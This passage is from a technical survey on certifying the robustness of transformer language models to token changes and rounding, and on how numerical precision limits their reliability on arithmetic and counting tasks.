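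A proof must also specify how the computer runs the model. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can control its own rounding and be correct about the real-number network, yet still be wrong about the deployed one. The order in which hardware adds numbers affects the result, and that order can vary with the device, the software and the number of prompts in a batch. Fixing the procedure removes some of this variation. When Khan and Kumar R fixed every pass after the prompt at five positions, decoding with and without guessed tokens gave identical text for all 100 prompts. A certificate for that procedure would still need a proven bound on rounding error.

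## Tighter certificates for changes to one token

A Lipschitz certificate for a large transformer is usually too weak to cover even one swapped token. For a single token, it is simpler to run the model on every possible replacement. More elaborate methods are useful when several tokens may change at once, or when the guarantee has to cover embedding vectors that lie between those of actual tokens.

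### Trying every replacement

A prompt of $n$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$ has $n(|V|-1)$ variants that differ from it in one token. With 100 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000, checking them all takes about 12.8 million forward passes, which is a lot of compute for one prompt but possible. Checking whether one particular digit matters takes only nine passes, and checking every single-digit change in a prompt with 20 digits takes 180.

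The result is exact for that prompt. It needs no Lipschitz constant, so it also works for mixture-of-experts models whose output is discontinuous. The tester can write the variants as text and let the tokenizer split them, which covers edits such as 999 to 1000 that change the number of tokens. The test also accounts for rounding errors, provided the deployed model runs exactly the same way.

Checking a longer answer takes hardly any more passes. The tester appends the original answer to each altered prompt and runs the model once. If every token of the answer still has the highest logit at its position, greedy decoding would produce the same answer. Rounding can differ between a single pass over the whole answer and token-by-token generation, so positions with tiny margins need a separate check.

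Exhaustive checking is impractical when many tokens can change. Two arbitrary changes among 100 positions give about $8 \times 10^{13}$ variants. Two changed digits out of 20 give only 15,390, but if all 20 digits can change, there are $10^{20}$ possible prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must try every input in the worst case, since any input it skips could be a counterexample.

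They propose approximating a one-layer transformer by a weighted automaton, a simpler kind of model that existing tools can analyse. But their construction needs the transformer's output on every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one-token beginnings and endings alone give $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ combinations.

### Intervals

Bound propagation covers infinitely many inputs in one calculation. It starts from a set of allowed embeddings and works out, step by step, what values each number inside the network could take. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, gives every number a lower and an upper limit.

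For a matrix multiplication, the upper limit of each output is a weighted sum that uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $2x - 3y$ lies between −3 and 2. For ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, applying the function to both input limits gives the output limits.

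An attention layer needs three more steps:

1. A score is a sum of products of query and key entries. The range of each product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their limits.
2. A token's attention weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower limit and all the other scores are at their upper limits. It is largest in the opposite case.
3. The output is a sum of weights times values, so the product rule applies again.

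Every step is valid, but intervals don't record that two quantities depend on the same input. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the interval for $x - x$ runs from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.

This matters in attention because one changed token can affect both a query and a key. Suppose a change $t$ between −1 and 1 has spread through an earlier layer, so that a query is $2+t$ and a key is $2-t$. Their product is $4-t^2$, which lies between 3 and 4. Each factor lies between 1 and 3, so multiplying their intervals gives a range of 1 to 9 for the product. If the only other token has a fixed score of 4, the true attention weight lies between 0.27 and 0.50, but the interval bounds are 0.05 and 0.99. Later layers start from this range and widen it further.

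### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each number the network computes by two linear functions of the changed embedding instead of two constants. It is exact for $x - x$, because the two terms cancel. It is also exact for matrices applied in succession, whereas multiplying their Lipschitz constants can overestimate the change.

The difficult part is multiplying two quantities that both change. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, solved this for attention. Let a query entry $q$ lie between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and a key entry $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$. Neither $(q-q_L)(k-k_L)$ nor $(q-q_L)(k_U-k)$ can be negative, and expanding them gives

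$$k_L q + q_L k - q_L k_L \;\le\; qk \;\le\; k_U q + q_L k - q_L k_U$$

Both limits are linear in $q$ and $k$. In the example, the lower limit is 3 for every $t$ and the upper limit is $5+2t$, so the score lies between 3 and 7.

Starting from $(q_U-q)(k-k_L)$ gives a second valid upper limit, $5-2t$. Any weighted average of two valid upper limits is also valid, and here the plain average is 5 because the terms in $t$ cancel. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, mix the two upper limits in this way, and the two lower limits as well. One version of their method, BuFFeT, picks one of the two limits for each product by a simple rule. The other searches for good mixtures by gradient descent.

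| Method | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 to 9 | 0.05 to 0.99 |
| One pair of linear limits | 3 to 7 | 0.27 to 0.95 |
| Average of two upper limits | 3 to 5 | 0.27 to 0.73 |
| True range | 3 to 4 | 0.27 to 0.50 |

The table converts score ranges directly to weights. To keep linear functions throughout, Shi and colleagues bound each exponential between two straight lines, add the results, and treat the division in softmax as multiplication by a reciprocal.

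The method finally produces a lower bound $c + a^\top\delta$ on the difference between the top logit and a rival, where $\delta$ is the change to the embedding. Over a ball of radius $\rho$, the smallest value of this bound is $c - \rho\|a\|$. If this is positive for every rival, the prediction can't change within the ball. Both $a$ and $c$ depend on the radius through the ranges of values inside the network, so the verifier recomputes them for each radius it tries as it searches for the largest one that passes.

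Bounding each attention weight separately also loses information, because the weights must sum to one. Suppose the first of three weights lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.2 and 0.5, and the third between 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges alone would allow the first two to both be 0.5. But the first and third weights add up to at least 0.6, so the second is at most 0.4, and the first token always gets the most attention. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the sum-to-one constraint into its bounds.

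*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) gives the best possible bound on a weighted average when only the separate range of each score is known. Raising a token's score raises the average exactly when the token's value is above the current average. In the worst case, all tokens with values above some threshold therefore have their highest scores, and all others have their lowest. With 100 tokens, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations of highest and lowest scores, but only about 100 of them need checking. Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested the method on small image models. A tighter bound would require tracking how scores depend on each other or on the values.

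### How far the bounds reach

Shi and colleagues tested intervals and linear relaxation on transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. They changed one word's embedding at a time and measured the largest Euclidean change that each method could certify. They also tried every word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that changed the label. These are the averages on Yelp reviews:

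| Layers | Intervals | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | $7.1\times10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

With intervals, adding a second layer shrinks the certified radius by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third shrinks it by another factor of 300. With linear relaxation, each added layer shrinks it by a factor of two to three. The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes with depth, so the deeper models don't seem to be more sensitive to real words. But part of the gap between the certified radius and that distance may be real, since a vector between two words could change the label at a shorter distance than any word does. On a second dataset, SST, the three-layer radius was 0.173, and the nearest harmful word was 0.590 away.

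These small experiments used models with at most three layers, and each average covers ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 tokens. The models also normalized without dividing by the standard deviation, which makes tight bounds easier to prove. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT because it was too difficult to verify tightly.

The word search already gives exact results for single-word replacements. Its cost is proportional to the vocabulary size for one position and exponential in the number of positions that can change, although Shi and colleagues describe it as exponential in the vocabulary size. With two changed positions, they could no longer run the search, but linear relaxation still certified average radii of 0.290, 0.078 and 0.035 for one, two and three layers on Yelp. These are about half to three fifths of the radii for one position, though on sentences of at most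 16 tokens.

The certified radii partly reflect what the models respond to. For a one-layer model on SST, Shi and colleagues picked the word in each sentence with the smallest certified radius relative to the norm of its embedding. These words carried stronger sentiment on average than those picked by gradient size. The words with the largest radii were almost perfectly neutral.

Much of the computation time comes from attention. Tracing linear bounds backwards through attention connects every position with every other, so Shi and colleagues calculate the bounds forwards through attention layers and backwards through the rest. On a smaller Yelp model, this took 26 seconds and certified an average radius of 0.946, compared with 140 seconds and 0.947 for a fully backward calculation. A fully forward calculation took 12 seconds but certified an average radius of only 0.599.

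Liu and colleagues compared BuFFeT with this method on models of up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. With one layer, the methods performed about equally. With six layers, the version that searches for mixtures certified radii up to 3.6 times as large. This improvement is only about as large as the loss from one or two extra layers in the earlier experiments.

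### Synonyms and certified training

To certify word replacements instead of small shifts, one can draw a box around the embeddings of all the permitted words. This fails if any word may replace any other at any position. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* explains that the same box, containing the whole vocabulary, then applies at every position, so it includes every possible text of that length. The limit on how many words may change is lost, and only a classifier that gives all those texts the same label could pass.

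Researchers therefore usually restrict replacements to a short list of synonyms. If each of 20 words has eight synonyms, one calculation covers $9^{20}$ (about $10^{19}$) sentences. The list also defines which changes should not affect the answer. Digits in arithmetic problems usually have no such list.

Intervals are very loose for ordinary networks, but training can make them tighter. At each step, certified training calculates the lowest possible logit for the correct label and the highest possible logits for the others over all permitted replacements, and adjusts the weights to improve this worst case. The network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow, which limits how strongly it can respond to its input. According to Shi and colleagues, two groups used this approach in 2019 to train convolutional and recurrent text classifiers.

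Linear limits also help when several tokens can change. The lower limit on the logit difference becomes $c + \sum_i a_i^\top\delta_i$, which has one term per changed position. One can therefore find the worst replacement at each position separately and add the results. For six digits, this takes 60 small calculations instead of running the model on a million prompts. However, the linear limits must hold over a region that contains all the digit embeddings, and this region may be so large that the limits are too loose to certify anything.

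### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the model on many random variants of a text and takes a majority vote. It needs no access to the model's weights, so it works for models of any size.

Suppose a text has $n$ words, and each variant keeps $s$ of them at random and hides the rest. If someone changes $d$ words, a variant stays exactly the same whenever all $d$ changed words are hidden. The probability of any label therefore changes by at most

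$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\bigg/\binom ns$$

If a text has 20 words and four remain visible, changing one word gives $\Delta = 0.2$. With two possible labels, the vote is safe if the leading label has a probability above 0.7. For two changed words, that probability must be above 0.87. Three changed words give $\Delta = 0.51$, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Hiding more words would extend the guarantee but give the model fewer words to base its prediction on.

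The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the model's answer to the original text. It is also statistical, because there are too many variants to run them all.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied smoothing to GPT-3.5 with 1,000 variants per text and 95% confidence. The method fills the hidden positions with similar words, groups the variants by meaning, and counts only the largest group. The average certified radius was 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. RanMASK, an earlier method that leaves the words hidden, averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

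There are reasons to doubt the larger radii. The bound $\Delta$ applies to the vote over all variants, but CluCERT counts only the votes in the largest group. Discarding the other variants can widen the lead without making the model more stable, and changing a word could change which group is largest. Filling a hidden position with a synonym of the original word also invalidates the argument, because the variant then depends on the hidden word. The radius also counts changes to a shortened text, from which a language model has removed less important words, and changing one word of the full text might change which words remain.

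The maths result would be a bad sign even if the certificates were valid. The certificates cover replacing any word with any other, including one number with another, so a radius of one or more means that the majority vote gives the same answer after a number changes, although the correct answer will usually be different.

### Lipschitz constants per edit

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* keeps the Lipschitz approach but measures changes to the text in single-character edits. If one edit can change the difference between two logits by at most $G$, the prediction does not change under up to $\lfloor m/G \rfloor$ edits, where $m$ is the margin. For example, with $G = 1$ and a margin of 2.7, the prediction stays the same under up to two edits.

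The method, LipsLev, calculates $G$ by multiplying constants layer by layer. The network's layers process sequences of vectors rather than characters, so LipsLev uses a version of edit distance for vectors. Replacing a vector adds the distance between the old and new vectors, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. The edit distance is the smallest total that turns one sequence into the other. Inserting a short vector at the start therefore adds little to the distance, even though every later vector moves by one position.

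For 38.80% of texts in AG-News, a collection of news articles, LipsLev gave the correct classification and proved that no single edit could change it. For two edits, the share was 13.93%. Computing the certificate takes one forward pass and is at least 10,000 times faster than the earlier methods in the comparison.

The classifiers are convolutional, so each layer combines only a few neighbouring characters at a time, in the same way throughout the text. An inserted character therefore affects nearby outputs and only shifts the rest. In a transformer, an extra token can take attention weight at every later position and also changes the positions of the tokens after it. A similar bound for transformers would have to limit both effects.

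Precision-sensitive tasks still make other prompts harder to certify when distance is measured by counting edits. If one edit must turn a margin of 5 for one answer into a margin of 5 for another, $G$ is at least 10 for that pair of answers, so any other prompt with the same two candidate answers needs a margin of at least 10 before the constant certifies a single edit.

### Proving that the model ignores part of a prompt

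*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) considers a prompt made of a fixed text, a free string of limited length and a fixed last token. The fixed text overwhelms the model if the model predicts the same next token for every possible free string. This definition covers changes to many tokens at once and doesn't depend on distances between embeddings.

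Their algorithm calculates an upper limit $W$ on how much any logit can differ between two free strings. It then runs the model on one example. If $W$ is less than half the margin, no other token can have the highest logit.

The main part of $W$ comes from attention, and here dilution makes the proof easier. The free tokens' total share of the attention at the last position is at most

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{free}} e^{s_j^{\max}}}{\sum_{\text{fixed}} e^{s_i^{\min}} + \sum_{\text{free}} e^{s_j^{\max}}}$$

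where $s^{\max}$ and $s^{\min}$ are limits on the scores. If 20 free tokens have scores of at most 2 and 500 fixed tokens have scores of at least 1, the free tokens get at most 9.8% of the attention. With only 50 fixed tokens, they could get 52%.

In the model that Stambler and colleagues define, normalization uses the mean and variance of each embedding entry across the whole text, so a free token can rescale every other token's vector. Ordinary layer normalization works within one position, so it wouldn't have this effect in the first layer.

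Stambler and colleagues tested one small single-layer model and allowed the free string to be only a reordering of a given passage. Reordering leaves the means and variances unchanged, which gives much tighter bounds. The restriction still allows a huge number of prompts, with more than $10^{21}$ orderings for one passage, a line from *Hamlet*. They found fixed texts that provably overwhelmed the model. The bound on the logits fell sharply when the prompt reached about 180 tokens and again at about 350.

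Some proofs still held as the model generated more text, while others failed after a few tokens. In principle, the method extends to deeper models by multiplying Lipschitz constants, but Stambler and colleagues found the resulting bounds too loose to use.

A proof of this kind can also show that the model must be wrong for some inputs, if the free string contains a number that should determine the answer, or the order of two lines of code. Stambler and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could use overwhelming text to make a model ignore part of its instructions.

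### The largest certified transformers

The largest model in these studies is GPT-3.5, but its certificates are statistical and concern a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues report the largest experiment on certifying a model's own next token, using GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. They allowed every entry of every embedding in a short text to change by up to $\varepsilon$ and tried to certify that the top token would stay ahead of all 50,256 others. They succeeded for 98% of 50 texts at $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002.

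These results are not strict proofs. The method approximates the model using its Jacobian at the original input and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues estimate that allowance from random samples and multiply it by 2. When they multiplied by 1.5 instead, a search found two certified texts whose top token could change. The search found no counterexample with the factor of 2, but it could have missed one.

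Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for the allowance that uses a product of Lipschitz constants instead of sampling. In one case on a four-layer toy model, the formula gave 249, while sampling gave 0.22. An estimate far below a valid upper limit can still be too small, although they treat the gap as evidence that sampling is safe.

The changes are also much smaller than those caused by a token swap. In BERT-tiny, another model they tested, even the two closest tokens differ by 0.030 in at least one entry, which is 15 times the largest $\varepsilon$.

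Zhang and colleagues do have strict proofs for the first attention layer of GPT-2. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, they proved in 70.2% of cases that the token receiving the most attention stays the same. A search for counterexamples showed that the true share is at most 72.7%, so the proofs miss at most 2.5% of cases. The proofs don't cover the later layers or the output.

Liu and colleagues give strict proofs about the outputs of transformers with up to six layers, the largest models with such proofs in the work discussed here. Their proofs cover sentiment labels when one word's embedding shifts.

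## Reliability in arithmetic, counting and other precision-sensitive tasks

A proof that changing one word does not change the output is useful for a sentiment classifier. In arithmetic, such a proof often indicates an error, because changing a digit usually should change the answer. The two-point bound proves that a model can answer correctly only if its output moves a lot when certain tokens change. It does not imply that high sensitivity causes errors, so it does not show that arithmetic makes transformers fragile.

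### When a steep function goes wrong

A transformer can be very sensitive to a single digit and still do arithmetic reliably. A pocket calculator's display changes whenever a digit changes, and the calculator is reliable because the keys deliver each digit exactly. A transformer also receives exact input, since the embedding of "7" is the same vector every time. A steep change in output between "7" and "8" therefore doesn't matter if the output is right at both. Errors have other causes. Rounding and quantization, which stores numbers on a coarse grid to save memory, can both shift the vectors inside the model. A change of wording can shift the output although the answer should stay the same, and training can get a steep function slightly wrong.

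Suppose two prompts differ only in whether they contain "7" or "8", and the embeddings of these tokens are 0.5 apart. If the logit difference between the two correct answers falls steadily from 5 to −5 on the line between the embeddings, its slope is 20, which requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 20/√2 ≈ 14.1. Ideally the model switches answers halfway. If training puts the switch 0.1 too close to "7", the margins become 3 and 7, and both answers are still correct. If the embeddings are only 0.1 apart, the same change in logits needs a slope of 100, and the same error puts the switch beyond "7", so the model gives the answer for "8" in both cases. A steeper function leaves less room for training error, although training can correct the mistake if its examples include both prompts.

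A model can be sensitive to digits without being sensitive to wording, because its single-token constant can differ between positions. If the constant is 14.1 at the digit but 0.5 at the word "large", swapping "large" for a synonym 0.5 away moves the logits by at most 0.25, which cannot overturn a margin above 0.36. This is difficult to achieve because a token's relevance depends on context. The 7 affects the number of apples in "Anna has 7 apples and buys 5 more" but not in "Anna is 7 and buys 5 apples", so the model has to respond strongly to it in the first sentence and hardly at all in the second.

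### How far rounding moves the output

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Rounding to this format changes a number by at most 1/256 of its size, so an embedding of length 1 moves by at most 0.004. With a Lipschitz constant of 14.1, the logits move by at most 0.055 and the margin between any two logits changes by at most 0.078. Reversing a margin of 5 would require a change about 64 times as large.

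The table compares this with quantization to 8 and 4 bits. It assumes that the embedding's entries roughly follow a normal distribution and that an evenly spaced grid covers four standard deviations on each side of zero. The quantization figures are for typical rounding errors, not the worst case.

| Format | Embedding moves by | Logits move by at most | Margin changes by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
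| bfloat16 | at most 0.004 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
| 8-bit grid | about 0.009 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 4-bit grid | about 0.15 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Even the 4-bit grid does not overturn a margin of 5 here, though it could overturn margins below about 3. Rounding an embedding gives the same result every time, so a developer can treat the rounded vector as the model's embedding and train with it.

Rounding inside the network is a bigger problem because it happens at every operation in every layer, and later layers can amplify the errors. High sensitivity can therefore do harm if the network is sensitive in the directions of the rounding errors.

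Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, calculate how large the accumulated error can get. They describe each component by its condition number, which is the local Lipschitz constant in relative terms:

$$\kappa = \frac{\|J\|\,\|x\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

If the Jacobian has norm 10, the input length 2 and the output length 5, then $\kappa = 4$, and a relative input error of 0.4% becomes a relative output error of about 1.6% at most. For a transformer with $N$ identical layers, their bound on the relative error contains the factor

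$$\Big(1 + 4\sqrt d\;\big\|\,|K|^\top|Q|\,\big\|\;\mathrm{cond}(K^\top Q)\Big)^N$$

where $|K|$ and $|Q|$ are the key and query matrices with all entries made positive, and cond is the ratio between a matrix's largest and smallest stretch. Even if both matrix terms were 1, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 would have a factor of $257^{32}$, or about $10^{77}$. As with the product of Lipschitz constants, the bound is valid but vacuous.

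Simulations by Budzinskiy and colleagues give a better idea of typical errors. They ran 5,000 random transformers with 20 dimensions and 40 layers, rounding every intermediate value to a fixed number of digits. The average relative error grew almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude smaller. A few extreme cases can produce such a gap. For example, if one run in a thousand has an error of 1,000 and the others have 0.001, the average is about 1 and the median is 0.001.

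Scaling up the product $K^\top Q$, which controls how strongly attention scores respond to the vectors, increased the error in proportion to the scale factor at 10 layers and roughly with its square at 20. The bound allows growth with the tenth and twentieth powers, respectively. One suggested remedy is to compute attention scores and softmax at higher precision than the rest. The results show that large errors can be rare, but the networks had random weights, so the results don't establish how rare such errors are in a trained model.

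In trained models, rounding mostly matters where two tokens nearly tie. In the small Qwen model mentioned earlier, changing the batch size flipped about 0.19% of token choices. If flips were independent, a 500-token answer would have about a 61% chance of containing at least one, and a 2,000-token answer about a 98% chance.

A small change to the input can correct some answers and make others wrong, so overall accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many answers change. If a change of number format turned 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right, its accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. A user who asks a question once would still have less reason to rely on the answer.

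### When rounding removes a difference

Rounding can also make a model too insensitive. If two values are close enough, they round to the same number, and later layers cannot distinguish them.

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, in exact arithmetic, a transformer with random starting weights, trained by gradient descent, gives any two different prompts different vectors at the final position with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same vector. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all positions in one layer. It works from left to right, trying vocabulary tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector.

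The theorem implies that changing a digit nearly always changes the vector that determines the next token, but it sets no minimum size for that change. Under dilution, the change can shrink in proportion to $1/n$ without ever reaching zero, so distinct vectors do not guarantee distinct answers.

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) tested how much rounding it takes for different texts to end up with the same vector. The study ran up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts through Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, then rounded the stored final-position vectors to an even grid. At 8 bits, no two texts had the same vector. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of texts shared a vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers, which is a tiny share of the roughly five billion pairs that 100,000 texts can form.

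Rounding cannot make two vectors of width $d$ equal if they are a distance $m$ apart and the grid spacing is below $m/\sqrt d$. For a width of 4,096, this means a spacing below $m/64$. Each layer's grid had to reach the largest entry in any of that layer's vectors, so a single outlier made the grid coarser for every other entry. A grid that adapts to outliers could do better.

Von Strauss ran the models at 16 bits and rounded only the stored vectors, so no rounding error passed from one layer to the next, as it would in a real quantized model. Most of the texts were also unrelated. Two prompts that differ in one digit would probably have vectors much closer together, which would collide on a finer grid.

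The study also reports that the smallest output change per changed token falls as texts get longer. This follows largely from how the study chose its pairs, rather than from dilution of each token's effect. Two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ at nearly every position, so dividing by the number of changed tokens gives a figure about 32 times smaller than for texts of 16 tokens, even if the vectors are equally far apart. The distance between nearest neighbours, relative to the length of the vectors, stayed fairly stable as texts got longer.

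### Precision and arithmetic

To do arithmetic without writing out the working, a model must hold intermediate results in its internal vectors, and these results can need many bits. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, prove how wide a transformer with a fixed number of layers must be for three tasks. "Low precision" means that every internal number has a fixed number of bits, such as 4 or 8. "Standard precision" means that the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, which they consider a fair description of 32-bit numbers at current prompt lengths. In the table, $n$ is the number of digits.

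| Task | Width at low precision | Width at standard precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | of order $n^2$ is enough | a fixed width is enough |
| Adding many numbers | must grow faster than any polynomial | a fixed width is enough |
| Multiplying two numbers | must grow faster than any polynomial | of order $n^2$ is enough |

When a model adds many numbers, the total of a single column can be too large for one low-precision internal number to hold. A column of 100 digits can add up to anything from 0 to 900, while an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values and a 4-bit number only 16. The model can spread the total over several internal numbers, but Feng and colleagues show that for large enough problems even a polynomial number of them is too few. Their proof uses the known result that a fixed-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs more than polynomially many gates to decide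 whether most of its inputs are ones. Low-precision transformers of fixed depth and polynomial size are no more powerful than fixed-depth circuits with polynomially many of these gates, and adding many numbers is at least as hard as deciding the majority.

Multiplication is hard for the same reason, because it can be used to count. For example, writing the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1 with a zero between each pair gives 1,000,101, and multiplying that by 1,010,101 gives 1,010,203,020,201. The middle digit, 3, is the number of ones among the original four bits.

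Adding two numbers is easier because most digits affect only a small part of the answer. A carry passes through a column only if the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten for random digits. The chance that a change in the last digit affects the answer five columns further left is at most 1 in 10,000, because the carry must pass through the four columns in between. This happens when 49,999 + 50,000 becomes 49,999 + 50,001, which changes the answer from 99,999 to 100,000. In multiplication, changing one digit usually changes several digits of the answer. For example, 382 × 3,672 is 1,402,704 and 383 × 3,672 is 1,406,376, which differ in four of their seven digits.

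Feng and colleagues also trained transformers on these tasks and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at different precisions. The models added two numbers adequately at low precision, but they got much worse at multiplying and at adding many numbers as precision fell, particularly on larger problems. These results agree with the theory, although the theorems don't give the length at which a 4-bit model must fail, and a trained model may fail at much shorter lengths for other reasons.

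In theory, storage limits a transformer's reliability on these tasks. If two different column totals are represented by the same internal numbers, the output cannot reflect the difference between them, and a smaller Lipschitz constant would not help.

### Two ways to count

Counting errors can have several causes that look alike from outside the model. Yehudai and colleagues describe two methods a transformer could use to count the occurrences of a given token in a list.

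The histogram method needs at least as many dimensions as there are different tokens, so that all the embeddings can be at right angles to each other. Attention takes a plain average of the list's embeddings. The dot product of this average with the embedding of "7" is the share of 7s in the list, and multiplying it by the list's length gives the number of 7s.

When there are more tokens than embedding dimensions, some pairs of embeddings must have a nonzero dot product, so copies of one token change the count of another. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and a list contains 500 copies of "7" and 500 copies of a token whose embedding has a dot product of 0.02 with that of "7". The method gives a count of 510 instead of 500. With 128,000 such embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product of 0.015 or more in absolute value. This sensitivity is harmful because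 the count of 7s depends on tokens that should not affect it.

The second method works for any number of different tokens. It counts how many times the last token appears in the list. The last token attends only to tokens equal to itself, so if there are $c$ of them, each gets a weight of $1/c$. The last token also carries a mark, which therefore has weight $1/c$ in the weighted average, and a feed-forward block turns this weight into $c$.

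In the second step, the block has to turn a small change in the weight into a change of 1 in the count. Going from 100 copies to 101 changes the weight by only about 0.0001. For $c$ copies the slope is about $c^2$, which is 10,000 for 100 copies and a million for 1,000. Rounding the weight to bfloat16 makes some neighbouring counts indistinguishable, because the reciprocals of the 76 counts from 181 to 256 round to at most 54 different numbers. A model could avoid this by keeping the weight at 32 bits or by spreading the information over several entries.

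Yehudai and colleagues instead see the size of the feed-forward block as the main obstacle. They state that a ReLU block needs a number of neurons proportional to the largest count $n$ to compute $1/x$ to within one half. In their proof, they wrongly claim that no straight line can approximate the curve between the counts $k-3$ and $k$. Between 97 and 100, for example, a straight line is off by only about 0.02. The straight pieces can get longer as the counts rise, with bends at 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so about $\sqrt n$ pieces are enough. For counts up to 1,000 that means about 31 pieces, which is few enough for any current model. The steepness remains, because it comes from the function $1/x$ itself.

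For the other task, counting the most frequent token, they prove a limit on one-layer models that doesn't depend on steepness. The proof splits the list in two and bounds how much information about the first half can reach the output. Each attention head passes on a fixed number of entries, each with a fixed number of bits. For the model to solve the task, the total across heads must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of the vocabulary size and the list length. With 4,096 entries of 16 bits, the total is 65,536 bits, so the limit only starts to matter for lists with tens of thousands of different tokens. It doesn't cover models with several layers.

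### What the counting experiments show

In the first version of their paper, Yehudai and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 8 to 128 dimensions to count in lists with 5 to 150 different tokens. For each width, they looked for the vocabulary size at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This size grew roughly in proportion to the width in both tasks, as the histogram method would suggest. However, they kept the average count at 10 by making each list ten times as long as the vocabulary, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of vocabulary size from that of list length. It also doesn't support the idea that crowded embeddings force a large Lipschitz constant, because the crowding theorem rules nothing out even for 150 tokens in eight dimensions.

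They then tested Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, by asking how often a number appears in a list. The error grew with the number of different values and was larger than for lists of the same length with only two values, so length alone does not explain it. Lists with more values also differ in other ways. For instance, if the tokenizer splits 12 into "1" and "2", a list with two-digit numbers contains extra copies of "1" that the model must leave out when counting the number 1.

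For a later version, they tested four open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5. The lists had 5 to 30 entries with two, four or eight different values, and each setting had ten lists. The models had to answer immediately with a number. Eight embeddings fit easily in a space of over 2,000 dimensions, so a lack of dimensions cannot explain errors on these lists. The models are also small and date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

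Another of their experiments suggests a more ordinary cause. Small transformers failed completely when the lists contained tokens that had never appeared in training, because training had never adjusted those tokens' embeddings. Yehudai and colleagues then replaced the learned embeddings either with positions along a single line or with fixed random vectors. Both versions could count the new tokens, and their error stayed flat as the vocabulary grew, even though neighbouring positions on a line are far closer together than random vectors, relative to the spread of the whole set. They conclude that ordinary tokenization is the fundamental bottleneck, but the result supports a narrower claim, that a model can't use an embedding it never learned.

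A test for a Lipschitz limit would have to vary the distance between embeddings while keeping the task the same, and none of these experiments does that. For example, a model could count a token in two kinds of list, one where the other tokens' embeddings are close to that token's and one where they are far from it. Both kinds would have the same length and the same number of different tokens. If close embeddings cause the errors, the model should make more errors on the first kind. Repeating the comparison at higher numerical precision would show whether rounding contributes.

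### Testing for consistency

A model can score well on average and still fail when someone repeats or slightly changes a question. If it has a 97% chance of being right on each of five independent tries, it has only an 86% chance of being right on all five. A lower consistency score therefore shows how often someone who keeps asking would get a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that small changes are especially harmful.

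Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, measured the effect of wording. They gave four models the same problems with many different instructions and calculated how much the answers varied, on a scale where 0 means that all answers agree. On MATH, a set of competition problems, these were the results:

| Model | Accuracy | Variation between answers |
|---|---|---|
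| Llama2-7b | 14.2% | 0.475 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 45.8% | 0.366 |
| Llama-R1-8b | 64.8% | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8b | 77.2% | 0.097 |

The more accurate models were also more consistent. This partly follows from how consistency is measured, since correct answers to a problem always agree with each other, while wrong answers can differ.

The problem stayed the same, so the right answer did too, and any variation was unwanted. A model that ignored its input would get a perfect score of 0. For precision-sensitive tasks, a test also needs pairs in which the answer must change, such as two sums that differ in one digit. Pasten and colleagues used pairs of Python functions of this kind, and the models were often not sensitive enough to the change. Reporting results for the two kinds of pairs separately would show whether a model is too sensitive or not sensitive enough, whereas a single robustness score combines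 the two errors.

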